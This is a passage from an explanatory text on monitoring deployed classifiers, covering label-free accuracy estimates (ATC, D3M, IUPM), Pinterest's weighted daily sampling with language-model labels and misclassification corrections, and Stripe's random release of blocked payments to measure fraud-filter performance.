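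A classifier's confidence scores have the same limitation, because the classifier calculates them from the inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper about models that rank stocks, proves that no summary of such scores can detect pure concept drift better than chance. The scores may still be informative about other shifts.

### A threshold on confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy from a classifier's confidence is to average its confidence across all predictions. If a filter is 92 percent confident on average, its estimated accuracy is 92 percent. This works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with a given level of confidence are right that often. Classifiers calibrated on one population seldom stay calibrated on another.

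Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold instead of assuming that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The operator runs the classifier on labelled examples from the old population and counts the errors, say 80 in 1,000, then finds the confidence level that exactly 80 of the 1,000 examples fall below. Suppose it is 0.7. If 15 percent of inputs from the new population have confidence below 0.7, the estimated error rate for that population is 15 percent.

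In the old sample, confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers are equally numerous by construction. The method assumes that this remains true after the shift. If it does, the method works even if the 80 least confident outputs are not the 80 mistakes.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text datasets, using labels for the shifted data only to check the estimates. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of their benchmarks. "Two models" is an alternative method that trains the classifier twice from different random starts and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which the two copies disagree.

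| Data and shift | Average confidence | Two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 images, natural shift | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Online comments, natural shift | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row, and on the ImageNet photos it is nearly exact. It does much worse in the last two rows, where the categories stay the same but contain subgroups that were absent from training, as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. An average error of 18 points is very large, since an estimate from just six randomly chosen labels would have a smaller error on average, whatever the true error rate.

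In a simplified model, Garg and colleagues show that ATC overestimates accuracy when the new examples cluster closer to the boundary between categories. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that, in practice, confidence-based methods also tend to underestimate the true error rate under shift. An operator who relied on them would tend to learn of a problem too late.

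A method that estimates accuracy well can also give poor estimates of the quantities an operator cares about more. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested estimates of sensitivity and precision. In one test on artificially shifted images, ATC was off by an average of 17 points with a single threshold and 8.5 points with a separate threshold for each category. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tried such estimators on chest X-rays and found important failure modes under simulated shifts.

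Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, attribute much of the difficulty of estimating accuracy without labels to methods that rely entirely on the outputs of the classifier being evaluated, so that the estimate inherits its biases. They combine the classifier's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measure how far the classifier agrees with the combination. This consistently improved the estimates in their experiments. It presumably works less well when both models make the same mistake.

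### Disagreement as a warning

Many different decision rules usually fit a classifier's training data about equally well. Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) looks for new inputs on which those rules give different answers, because the training data did not settle how to classify them. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe the method's three stages in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

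Developers first train the classifier with a last layer that represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. They then calibrate the monitor on 1,000 batches of held-out old inputs, without using labels. For each batch, they draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers from that range and record the largest share of the batch on which any set differs from the classifier's own output. In use, the operator calculates the same figure for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it exceeds 90 percent of the values recorded during calibration. When nothing has changed, about one batch in ten should cause a false alarm.

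The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. A heart disease classifier trained on patients in Cleveland and Hungary was applied to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. Another classifier recognised everyday objects in a newly collected set of photos. The third looked for cancer in lymph node images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm on a batch of 50 inputs. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training for each check. The last column shows the input-drift test that uses a second classifier.

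| Shift | D3M | Detectron | Input-drift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| New photos | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Lymph node images | 99% | 96% | 59% |

Detectron did better on two of the three tests, but D3M came fairly close and took much less computation to run. With batches of 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99 percent of the bad batches in all three tests. Its results were erratic with smaller batches. With 50 inputs, its detection rate on the heart disease test had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

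These results somewhat overstate how well D3M would work in practice, because the researchers chose its settings partly by how well it detected the shifts being tested. An operator cannot do that for a shift that has not happened yet. The researchers also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10 percent on old data, but an operator could apply the same filter by checking the monitor before launch.

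A further test used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals and a classifier that predicted death within 14 days. The classifier was trained on earlier data and lost little or no accuracy when applied to successive half-years from 2018 on. D3M raised few alarms over this period, while rival methods raised more false ones. The researchers then trained a classifier on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to data with growing numbers of patients over 85, which made it much less accurate. D3M and all the other methods detected this decline. D3M's main advantage over input-drift tests is therefore that it raises fewer false alarms when changes are harmless.

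The monitor's guarantees assume that the correct label for a given input is the same before and after the shift, so they do not cover concept drift. If messages that mention "nigeria" turn from harmless to fraudulent but look the same, the plausible rules agree with each other as much as before. Nguyen and colleagues also find that larger batches do not help when the plausible rules can already disagree with the classifier as much on old inputs as on new ones. In that case, the monitor detects a harmful shift hardly more often than it gives a false alarm. This is less likely with a more accurate classifier, because fewer alternative rules fit the old data as well as it does.

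### Carrying old labels forward

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) introduces IUPM, a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy when its population changes in small steps. The method matches each period's inputs with similar inputs from the period before, using optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total distance. It then follows these matches back to labelled examples from the first period and gives each new input their labels. The estimated accuracy is the share of the classifier's outputs that agree with these inherited labels.

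The key assumption is that similar inputs in consecutive periods have similar labels. If it holds, the error of the estimate after t periods is at most

L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + … + Lₜεₜ

where ε is the distance the inputs moved in a period and L is how quickly labels can change with distance. Each period adds a term, so the guarantee weakens as the labelled sample gets older.

IUPM treats an input's inherited label as uncertain when the input's matches lead back to examples with conflicting labels. Once the average uncertainty passes a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), reviewers label the most uncertain inputs of the current period, and the new labels replace the inherited ones.

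In one experiment, Koebler and colleagues rotated two interlocking crescents of data points by 2 degrees at a time for 100 steps. For a small neural network, ATC's estimate of accuracy was off by 37 percentage points on average and IUPM's by 10. Requesting labels cut IUPM's error to about 2 percentage points. It made ten requests, each for labels on half of the data points in that step, which covered about 5 percent of all the data points. Choosing data points at random instead of by uncertainty took more than twice as many requests for a similar result. Labels made a bigger difference on rotating clusters, where they cut IUPM's error from about 30 percentage points to 3.

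On handwritten digits gradually rotated through 180 degrees, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 48 points for ATC, 10 for IUPM and 7 for IUPM with labels. On photos with gradually increasing distortions, the errors were much closer, at 6.6, 5.4 and 4.9 points respectively. On rotated photos, ATC had a smaller error than IUPM without labels, at 5.6 points against 10.2.

The researchers also tested a real shift. They trained a classifier to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934, then tested it on portraits from 1936 to 2013. Accuracy held up until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. A likely reason for the drop is that male students around 1980 wore their hair much as female students had around 1930. IUPM was the only method whose estimate showed the drop, and when it used labels it had requested, its estimate also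 followed the recovery.

Unlike D3M, IUPM can follow some changes in P(y | x). In the crescent experiment, a spot that belonged to one crescent at the start may belong to the other by the end, and IUPM handles this because it can track the points as they move. But if the labels change while the inputs stay where they are, IUPM carries over the old labels. The matches do not conflict, so the uncertainty stays low and does not trigger a request for new labels. Abrupt shifts cause a different failure by breaking the chain of matches, and Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that IUPM may not be the best choice for shifts that are not gradual.

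### Directing reviewers and replacing them

The case for label-free methods is strongest where labels arrive late or never. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, by Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, describes this situation as common. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, calls labelled performance tracking clear and direct but better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring. A program can calculate ATC for each batch as it arrives.

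Such estimates are often accurate enough to be useful. ATC's error on the natural CIFAR-10 shift was about the same as that of a random sample of 100 labels, which misses a true error rate of 15 percent by nearly 3 points on average. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for binary classifiers on tabular data. The method gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, uses this weighting to recalibrate the classifier's confidence, and derives the expected accuracy. Kivimäki (2025) reports in *Confidence-based monitoring* that it gave the best estimates of all the methods tested across more than 900 combinations of dataset and model from US census data, but that it offers no guarantee under concept drift or when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones.

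The comparison with 100 labels leaves out that the operator of a random audit knows roughly how large the error is likely to be and can reduce it by labelling more examples. With an ATC estimate, the operator cannot tell whether it is off by 1 point or 18, even after collecting more unlabelled data.

Label-free methods are therefore well suited to deciding when and where to review. An operator can order extra labels when D3M raises an alarm or when ATC's estimate jumps, and a false alarm then wastes only some review time. Within a batch, reviewers can start with the inputs least like the training data. *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* proposes a check that flags such inputs, because confidence can become unreliable there. A separate random audit still has to continue whether or not there are alarms. The error rate among unusual or uncertain inputs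 is a poor guide to the overall error rate, and weighting cannot correct for this if the other inputs had no chance of selection.

Replacing review with these estimates is reasonable only if the operator has a reason from outside the data to believe that P(y | x) has stayed the same, and the new inputs resemble old ones that had labels. A postal company that reads handwritten postcodes may have such a reason when it opens a depot in another region, because a handwritten 7 still means 7 there, but it would also have to rule out a faulty scanner. Leest and colleagues note that research on these estimates has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and they study cases in which the population changes and the data deteriorate at the same time. A spam filter hardly ever meets the conditions for replacing review, because spammers keep changing their messages to defeat it.

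If labels arrive late, an estimate can substitute for measured accuracy until they do. A hospital that predicts 30-day readmissions could estimate this week's accuracy and check the estimate against actual readmissions a month later. A year of close matches would be a good reason to trust the next estimate, provided the next shift resembles the ones in that year.

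## Pinterest's daily sample of what users saw

Social platforms have much the same problem as spam filters, because people who post banned material keep changing it to get past the classifiers. Pinterest, where users share and collect images and videos, responds by labelling a new random sample every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy:

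θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the number of views item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A banned image with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as one with a single view, and an image that nobody saw doesn't count. Prevalence therefore mostly measures what Pinterest's enforcement missed or caught too late.

User reports can't replace sampling as a measure of prevalence, just as complaints couldn't replace an audit of the spam filter. Dobi and colleagues add that some users won't report the content because they were looking for it, and that rare categories produce too few reports to analyse. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

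A queue of flagged items is no better as a measure, even if reviewers label every item correctly. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 items and reviewers find that 600 violate the policy. Its precision is 60 percent, but the reviewers would have found the same 600 whether it had missed 50 violating items or 50,000. The count can also move in the wrong direction. If the platform lowers the threshold for flagging, reviewers find more violations while users see fewer. If a new kind of banned image appears that the classifier doesn't recognise, the queue looks the same but users see more violations. Reviewing the queue is still worthwhile because it removes harmful content and shows how often the classifier flags harmless content.

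Content that Pinterest removes by mistake barely affects prevalence, because a removed item gets no further views. 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto Moderation* reports that the site flagged an artist's painting of two clothed women embracing, and a stock photo of a man holding a gun on a telephone, supposedly for self-harm. The artist could usually get such decisions reversed, but the appeals took time. Measuring these mistakes requires a separate random sample of removed items. This is possible because reviewers can still look at a removed image, whereas a payments company that blocks a purchase never finds out whether it was fraud.

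### Drawing and weighting a day's items

Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless items. Pinterest's existing safety classifiers give each item a risk score s, and the system uses the score to sample risky items more heavily. Each item gets a weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ × (sⱼ + ε)

and its chance of selection in a single draw is its share of the total weight, pⱼ = wⱼ / Σ wₖ. The small constant ε is a floor that gives every item with at least one view some chance of selection, however harmless it looks to the classifiers. New items that have no score yet get a stand-in, such as the day's median. The full formula raises the views and the score to adjustable powers, but Pinterest normally sets both powers to 1.

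In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), also at Pinterest, report that about 80 percent of the sample came from the lowest tenth of the risk scale when views alone determined the chances of selection. With the score included, every tenth supplied at least 7 percent. Dobi and colleagues found that the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 across three policy areas.

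The day's population can contain tens of millions of items, and a program draws the sample in one pass. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the m items with the smallest results, where m is the day's label budget. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept.

Simply counting the violations in this sample would give far too high a figure, because the sampling favours risky items. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for that by counting each sampled item as one divided by its chance of selection:

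θ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

Both sums run over the sampled items. Statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. It is meant for draws that can pick the same item twice, but whether items can repeat makes little difference in a large population.

Take an invented platform with four items and a floor of 0.01:

| Item | Views | Risk score | Weight | Chance per draw | Views ÷ chance |
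|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 6,000 | 0.01 | 120 | 0.24 | 25,000 |
| Garden photo | 3,000 | 0.03 | 120 | 0.24 | 12,500 |
| Swimwear photo | 800 | 0.19 | 160 | 0.32 | 2,500 |
| Banned image | 200 | 0.49 | 100 | 0.20 | 1,000 |

The true prevalence is 200 of 10,000 views, or 2 percent. Suppose that five draws pick the recipe, the garden photo, the swimwear photo twice and the banned image. One draw in five is a violation, but the estimate is

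1,000 / (25,000 + 12,500 + 2,500 + 2,500 + 1,000) = 2.3 percent

For the 95 percent interval, let dᵢ = (CᵢYᵢ − θ̂Cᵢ)/pᵢ, which is how far draw i departs from the estimate, and let X̂ be the average of Cᵢ/pᵢ. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(Σ dᵢ² / (m(m − 1))) / X̂

which comes to 5.9 points. That is useless, as one would expect from five draws. If each row stood for a large group of similar items, 5,000 draws would bring the margin down to about 0.14 points. With chances based on views alone it would be 0.39 points, and getting it down to 0.14 would take about seven times as many labels.

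The same sample also yields estimates for particular countries or parts of the site. Pinterest records where each sampled item's views came from, and analysts count only the views from the relevant country or part of the site.

### When the risk score gets worse

The risk score comes from classifiers, and a shift in the population can make them worse at picking out violations. This does not bias the estimate. In any one draw, item j has a chance pⱼ of selection, and if the draw picks it, it adds CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ to the upper sum. On average it therefore adds

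pⱼ × CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ = CⱼYⱼ

which doesn't depend on the score at all. The same cancellation happens in the lower sum.

Worse classifier scores make the estimate less precise. If the classifiers in the example gave all four items the same score, the banned image would come up in 2 percent of draws instead of 20, and the margin with 5,000 draws would grow from 0.14 to 0.39 points. If they gave the banned image a score of 0 and left the others unchanged, it would come up in 0.5 percent of draws. Each time it did, it would count for about 40,000 views instead of 1,000, and the margin would be 0.77 points. Without the floor, it would never come up, and the estimate would be zero every day.

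However, an unbiased estimate is correct only on average. With 100 draws a day and a 0.5 percent chance of drawing a banned image each time, the sample would contain no banned images on about 61 percent of days, and the formulas would then give 0 percent, plus or minus 0. On a day with one banned image in the sample, they would give about 4 percent, twice the true value. A bad risk score increases the real uncertainty, but the interval calculated from a single day's sample may not show it.

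Dobi and colleagues simulated a worsening score on 300,000 artificial items, about 0.5 percent of them violations, with 10,000 draws per trial. Severe deterioration widened the interval by 63 percent, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true value. Relying too heavily on a good score also widened the interval. Raising the score to the fourth power increased violations to a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with extreme weights dominated every estimate.

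Pinterest's dashboards show the number of violations in each sample, and this number falls when the risk model's scores get worse. When staff replace the model, they calculate prevalence with both the old and new scores and check that the two estimates agree.

### Dividing the outputs into groups first

An operator can limit the damage from a poor score by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, before sampling. Marsigli, in the Amazon study, combines strata with unequal chances and calls the result stratified importance sampling. The strata depend only on things that are known without labels, such as the predicted category or the version of the model. Each stratum gets a share of the labels equal to its share of the outputs, and within each stratum the outputs most likely to be wrong, usually the least certain ones, have a higher chance of selection. The estimated error rate is

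ê = Σⱼ Wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) × Σᵢ zᵢ / (Nⱼqᵢ)

where Wⱼ is stratum j's share of all outputs, Nⱼ is the number of outputs in it and nⱼ the number of labels. For each sampled output, zᵢ is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is its chance of selection within the stratum. In a stratum of 1,000 outputs, an error with a selection chance of 0.004, four times the average, counts as a quarter of an error.

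Marsigli tested the method on six datasets with known labels. The table shows some of the results as efficiency relative to plain random sampling. A value of 6 means that a random sample would need about six times as many labels to be equally precise.

| Classifier | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Unequal chances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial classifier | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
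| Industrial classifier | 0.4% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 18.8% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains are largest for the two classifiers that are rarely wrong, where random sampling also wastes the most labels. In the breast cancer test, sampling with unequal probabilities alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the score predicted errors poorly, but adding strata made it better than random sampling.

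Combining strata with unequal chances is not always the best method. Strata fix the number of labels each group receives, which removes one source of random variation but also prevents the use of the score to give extra labels to the groups with the most errors. Marsigli proves that the combination is worse than unequal chances alone when that loss outweighs the gain. In the two rows where the combination came second, the gap was well within the margin of error. A method that adjusts its chances as labels arrive did better on the handwritten digits, at 10.31 with 100 labels, but it needs labels in several rounds.

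An operator would probably see somewhat smaller gains than these, because the table shows a selection of the settings Marsigli tried, and an operator has to choose the strata and the score before seeing any labels.

### Errors in the labels

Marsigli's method also assumes that the labels are always correct. Pinterest can't assume that, because its labels come from a large language model. The model receives the image or video frames, any accompanying text and a prompt with the policy, which experts have reviewed. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level.

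Let r be the labelling model's recall (another word for sensitivity) and f its false positive rate, the share of harmless content that it labels as a violation. The measured prevalence is then

θᴸ = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose 1,000 of a million views are of violating content, a true prevalence of 0.1 percent. With 90 percent recall, the model correctly labels 900 of them as violations. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it also wrongly labels 999 of the other 999,000 views as violations. The measured prevalence is then 1,899 in a million, or 0.19 percent, which is about 90 percent too high. More labels from the model don't correct this, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

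When violations are this rare, poor recall distorts the measured figure less than false positives do. If recall fell from 90 to 50 percent, the figure would still be 50 percent above the true one. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to keep false positives as low as possible while holding recall above a minimum. They add that the false positives are seldom innocuous and tend to be close to what the policy forbids, so an inflated figure still reflects content that users may dislike.

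False positives also distort trends. If the true prevalence doubled to 0.2 percent, the measured figure would rise by only 47 percent. An increase in the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.15 percent would raise the measured figure by 26 percent, even if what users saw stayed the same. Pinterest therefore treats sudden increases as suspect. Staff have the model label the same items again, and experts review the violations that affect the estimate most.

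### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Anyone who knows r and f can solve the equation above for the true prevalence:

θ = (θᴸ − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, the correct 0.1 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. The same calculation recovers the share of positives under label shift.

But r and f are themselves estimates. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless items and find that the model labelled 10 of them as violations. Their estimate of f is then 0.1 percent, with a Wilson interval from 0.05 to 0.18 percent. The formula gives a corrected prevalence of 0.15 percent at the lower end of that interval and 0.01 percent at the upper end, so even 10,000 human checks leave the answer uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

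*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4 percent, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because the false positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. Estimating the false positive rate from even fewer cases can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one false positive rate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that depended on it were below zero.

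The interval has to include this extra uncertainty. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use an adjusted version that works better with small samples, and show how to divide human labels between true positives and true negatives to make the interval as narrow as possible. When violations are rare, most of the checks should go to harmless items, which is how Pinterest plans its checks.

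Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's disagreement with human labels approaches the smallest change a team wants to detect. In the example, f is more than half of the measured prevalence, so the correction is needed when it is hardest to make well.

A cheaper way to remove the false positives is to have people review a random sample of the items that the model labelled as violations. If they checked 400 and confirmed 47 percent, the confirmed part of the measured 0.19 percent would be 0.09 percent, give or take about 0.01 percentage points. They would still have to divide by recall, which is harder to estimate because reviewers must search the items that the model passed, where only about 1 view in 10,000 involves a missed violation.

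No correction can work if the labeller finds nothing, because the measured rate is then zero whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automatic quality check on a food-ordering chatbot. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which people found 23 defects.

### Checks by people on a random subsample

The correction also fails if r and f come from a different population. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when the share of positives changes, as long as the labeller's error rates for positives and for negatives stay the same. This is the label-shift assumption applied to the labeller instead of the classifier.

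In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested that assumption on language models that grade other models' answers. For one grader on biology questions, r − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected results in one biology comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

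The labelling model's error rates will change as people keep inventing new ways around the rules, so Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Each item's chance of selection is known, so staff can weight these items in the same way as the main sample and estimate r and f for the content that users are seeing now. Unweighted error rates would be wrong for views as a whole if the model made more mistakes on popular or risky items.

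As with the sepsis charts, reviewers should not see the model's label before giving their own. The form used for human labelling in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed labellers the automatic verdict. A test found no sign that this had swayed them, but the test had only a 35 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

Pinterest also keeps a "golden set" of items labelled by its policy specialists. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes two regular tests that use it. In one, the labelling model classifies the newest additions, and a drop in quality suggests that it is failing on new kinds of content. In the other, the same model and prompt reclassify an old version of the set, so a different result points to a technical fault.

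The golden set can't replace the random subsample, because Tian and colleagues deliberately fill it with rare content and difficult cases, on which the model will make more mistakes than on ordinary traffic. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models had a false positive rate 0.6 percentage points higher than a single human reviewer's. If the true prevalence were 0.1 percent, the same difference on live traffic would inflate the estimate by about six times the true prevalence. Only checks on live traffic can show whether the difference is that large there.

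Human labels also contain errors. On the same tests, a majority vote of three human reviewers did clearly better than a single reviewer. Voting removes mistakes that reviewers make independently, but if they all misread an unclear policy in the same way, they will agree and still be wrong. Tian and colleagues therefore measure agreement between reviewers separately from agreement with the specialists.

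### Savings, and the figures Pinterest withholds

Dobi and colleagues report that the language model made labelling about 15 times faster than human review and more than 10 times cheaper. Tian and colleagues report that it was over 30 times cheaper and 10 times faster. They compare the model with a vote of three people, which may explain part of the difference. Pinterest now labels over a million items a day, and it measures prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. Human reviewers also see disturbing material less often.

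Pinterest also uses the labels in experiments that show different versions of the site to different users. Labelling a separate sample for every version would cost too much. Xu and colleagues instead use the daily sample to estimate, for each band of the risk score, the share of views that go to a given kind of content. They then apply those shares to each version's mix of scores to estimate how much of its viewing goes to that content, without labelling anything for the experiment itself. This assumes that a given score means the same thing in every version, but regular labels from the whole site keep the shares up to date.

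In about 300 checks, its 95 percent interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92 percent of the time. Both estimates rely on the same language model's labels, so their agreement doesn't show whether those labels are right. Xu and colleagues warn that the assumption can fail, for example if images with the same score are more often AI-generated in the art section than in home decor.

Pinterest does not publish its actual prevalence for sensitive policies, or the labelling model's recall and false positive rate for each policy. It reports the model's quality only as differences from a single human reviewer, whose error rates it also doesn't publish. Outsiders can rerun the simulations and check the formulas, but they can't calculate how much of any measured prevalence consists of false positives. They have to rely on the company for that, and for the claim that its human checks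 would reveal a problem in time.

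## Stripe's release of some payments it would have blocked

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, can't review the card payments its fraud classifier blocks the way Pinterest's reviewers can look at removed images. Its usual label is the chargeback, which happens when a cardholder disputes a purchase they didn't make and the bank takes the money back from the seller. A blocked payment never takes any money, so nobody disputes it, and the record doesn't show whether it came from a thief or an honest customer.

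Stripe eventually learns of most frauds it let through, but not of the honest customers it turned away. This is the selective labels problem, in which some cases have no labels because the classifier's own decisions prevent their outcomes from being observed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a decision system come from that same system. Turning away honest customers is expensive. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* cites a survey in which 33 percent of consumers said they would stop shopping at a business after one wrongly declined payment.

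The missing labels also damage the next classifier. If Stripe trained it only on completed payments, the data would lack the most obvious frauds. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's system, warned that new models would "forget" how to detect them. In another 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat described a model that Stripe retrained after a year with the same method and the same amount of data. It did much worse than its predecessor, first in validation and then in use. Manapat attributed most of the decline to Stripe's own blocking rather than to concept drift caused by fraudsters adapting.

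Labelling every blocked payment as fraud would fill the gap, but *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that some of those payments are false positives, so later models learn from wrong labels. If a classifier wrongly blocked honest customers who order from abroad, for example, each of those mistakes would enter the training data as fraud.

### One blocked payment in twenty

Michael Manapat, who worked on the problem at Stripe, described a different remedy in a 2015 talk also titled *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. Stripe would let through a small random fraction of the payments it was about to block, then wait to see which turned out to be fraud.

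Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 payments for risk from 0 to 100 and would block the 10,000 that score above 50. The software releases each of those 10,000 with 5 percent probability, so about 500 go through. Some months later, 400 of the 500 have proved fraudulent. Each released payment counts as 20 because it had a 1 in 20 chance of release. The 10,000 payments therefore included about 8,000 fraudulent ones and 2,000 legitimate ones, which puts the classifier's precision at about 80 percent. The Wilson interval for the number of legitimate payments is roughly 1,700 to 2,400.

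The same weights give the classifier's sensitivity. If the 90,000 payments with low scores included 1,000 frauds, there were about 9,000 frauds in all, and the classifier picked out 8,000 of them, or 89 percent. Without the weights, an analyst would count 1,400 frauds, only 400 of them with high scores, and estimate sensitivity at 29 percent. Manapat used the same proportions in his own invented example. Stripe also applied the weights in training, so that each released payment also represented 19 similar ones missing from the training data.

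Pinterest uses the same weighting for its daily sample, but it only has to label the violations it samples. Releasing the payments in this example let 400 thieves get their goods.

### Releasing fewer of the obvious frauds

Manapat therefore recommended that the chance of release should fall as the score rises. A payment that scores 51 could easily be legitimate, so its outcome is informative, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud. Dividing the same 10,000 payments into three bands shows the effect:

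| Score | Would-be blocks | Chance of release | Released | Frauds among them | Estimated frauds | Estimated good customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–60 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 150 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 61–80 | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 100 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 81–100 | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 20 | 4,000 | 0 |

The totals are the same as before, but 270 frauds go through instead of 400. The margin of error on the number of good customers also falls, from about 350 to about 260, because more of the released payments come from the bands where it is unclear whether a payment is fraudulent.

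Manapat suggested treating the cost as a budget, for example $10,000 a month for fraud that the operator knowingly lets through. At an average of $100 per fraud, that would cover 100 frauds. If every payment had the same chance of release, the operator could release about 125 of the 10,000 payments, and the estimate of 2,000 good customers would have a margin of error of about 700.

The records also let an operator test a new threshold without trying it on customers. If businesses complain about false alarms and Stripe considers blocking only payments that score above 60, it can expect, based on the table, that 1,500 more good customers would get through, along with 1,500 more frauds. Precision would rise from 80 to 93 percent and sensitivity fall from 89 to 72 percent. Analysts can evaluate any number of candidate models on the same records, as long as the software has logged each payment's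 score, its chance of release and what happened to it.

Very low chances of release make the estimates unstable, however. If one of the 20 payments released from the top band had been legitimate, it would have counted as 200 good customers. Manapat mentioned release rates as low as 1 in 10,000 for the highest scores. Stripe's running 90-day estimates jumped whenever one such payment entered or left the window.

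The calculation also treats payments as independent, but a thief whose card is declined will often try it again. If each attempt has its own 5 percent chance of release, a thief who tries ten times has a 40 percent chance of getting through at least once. Manapat's solution was to release or block all the payments in a checkout session together.

Insurers face a related choice when they decide which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent can make learning inconsistent, meaning the model may never learn the true pattern however many claims the insurer checks. The paper proposes an alternative that also picks claims at random, but gives more suspicious ones a higher chance. This weighting is the reverse of Manapat's because investigating a likely fraud saves the insurer money,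 while releasing one costs Stripe money.

### Chargebacks that come too late

Releasing some payments at random supplies the missing labels, but they still arrive slowly. A cardholder may take two months to notice a fraudulent purchase, so Manapat described leaving 60 days for disputes to arrive. A model that went live at the end of December was trained on payments up to September and validated on payments from October.

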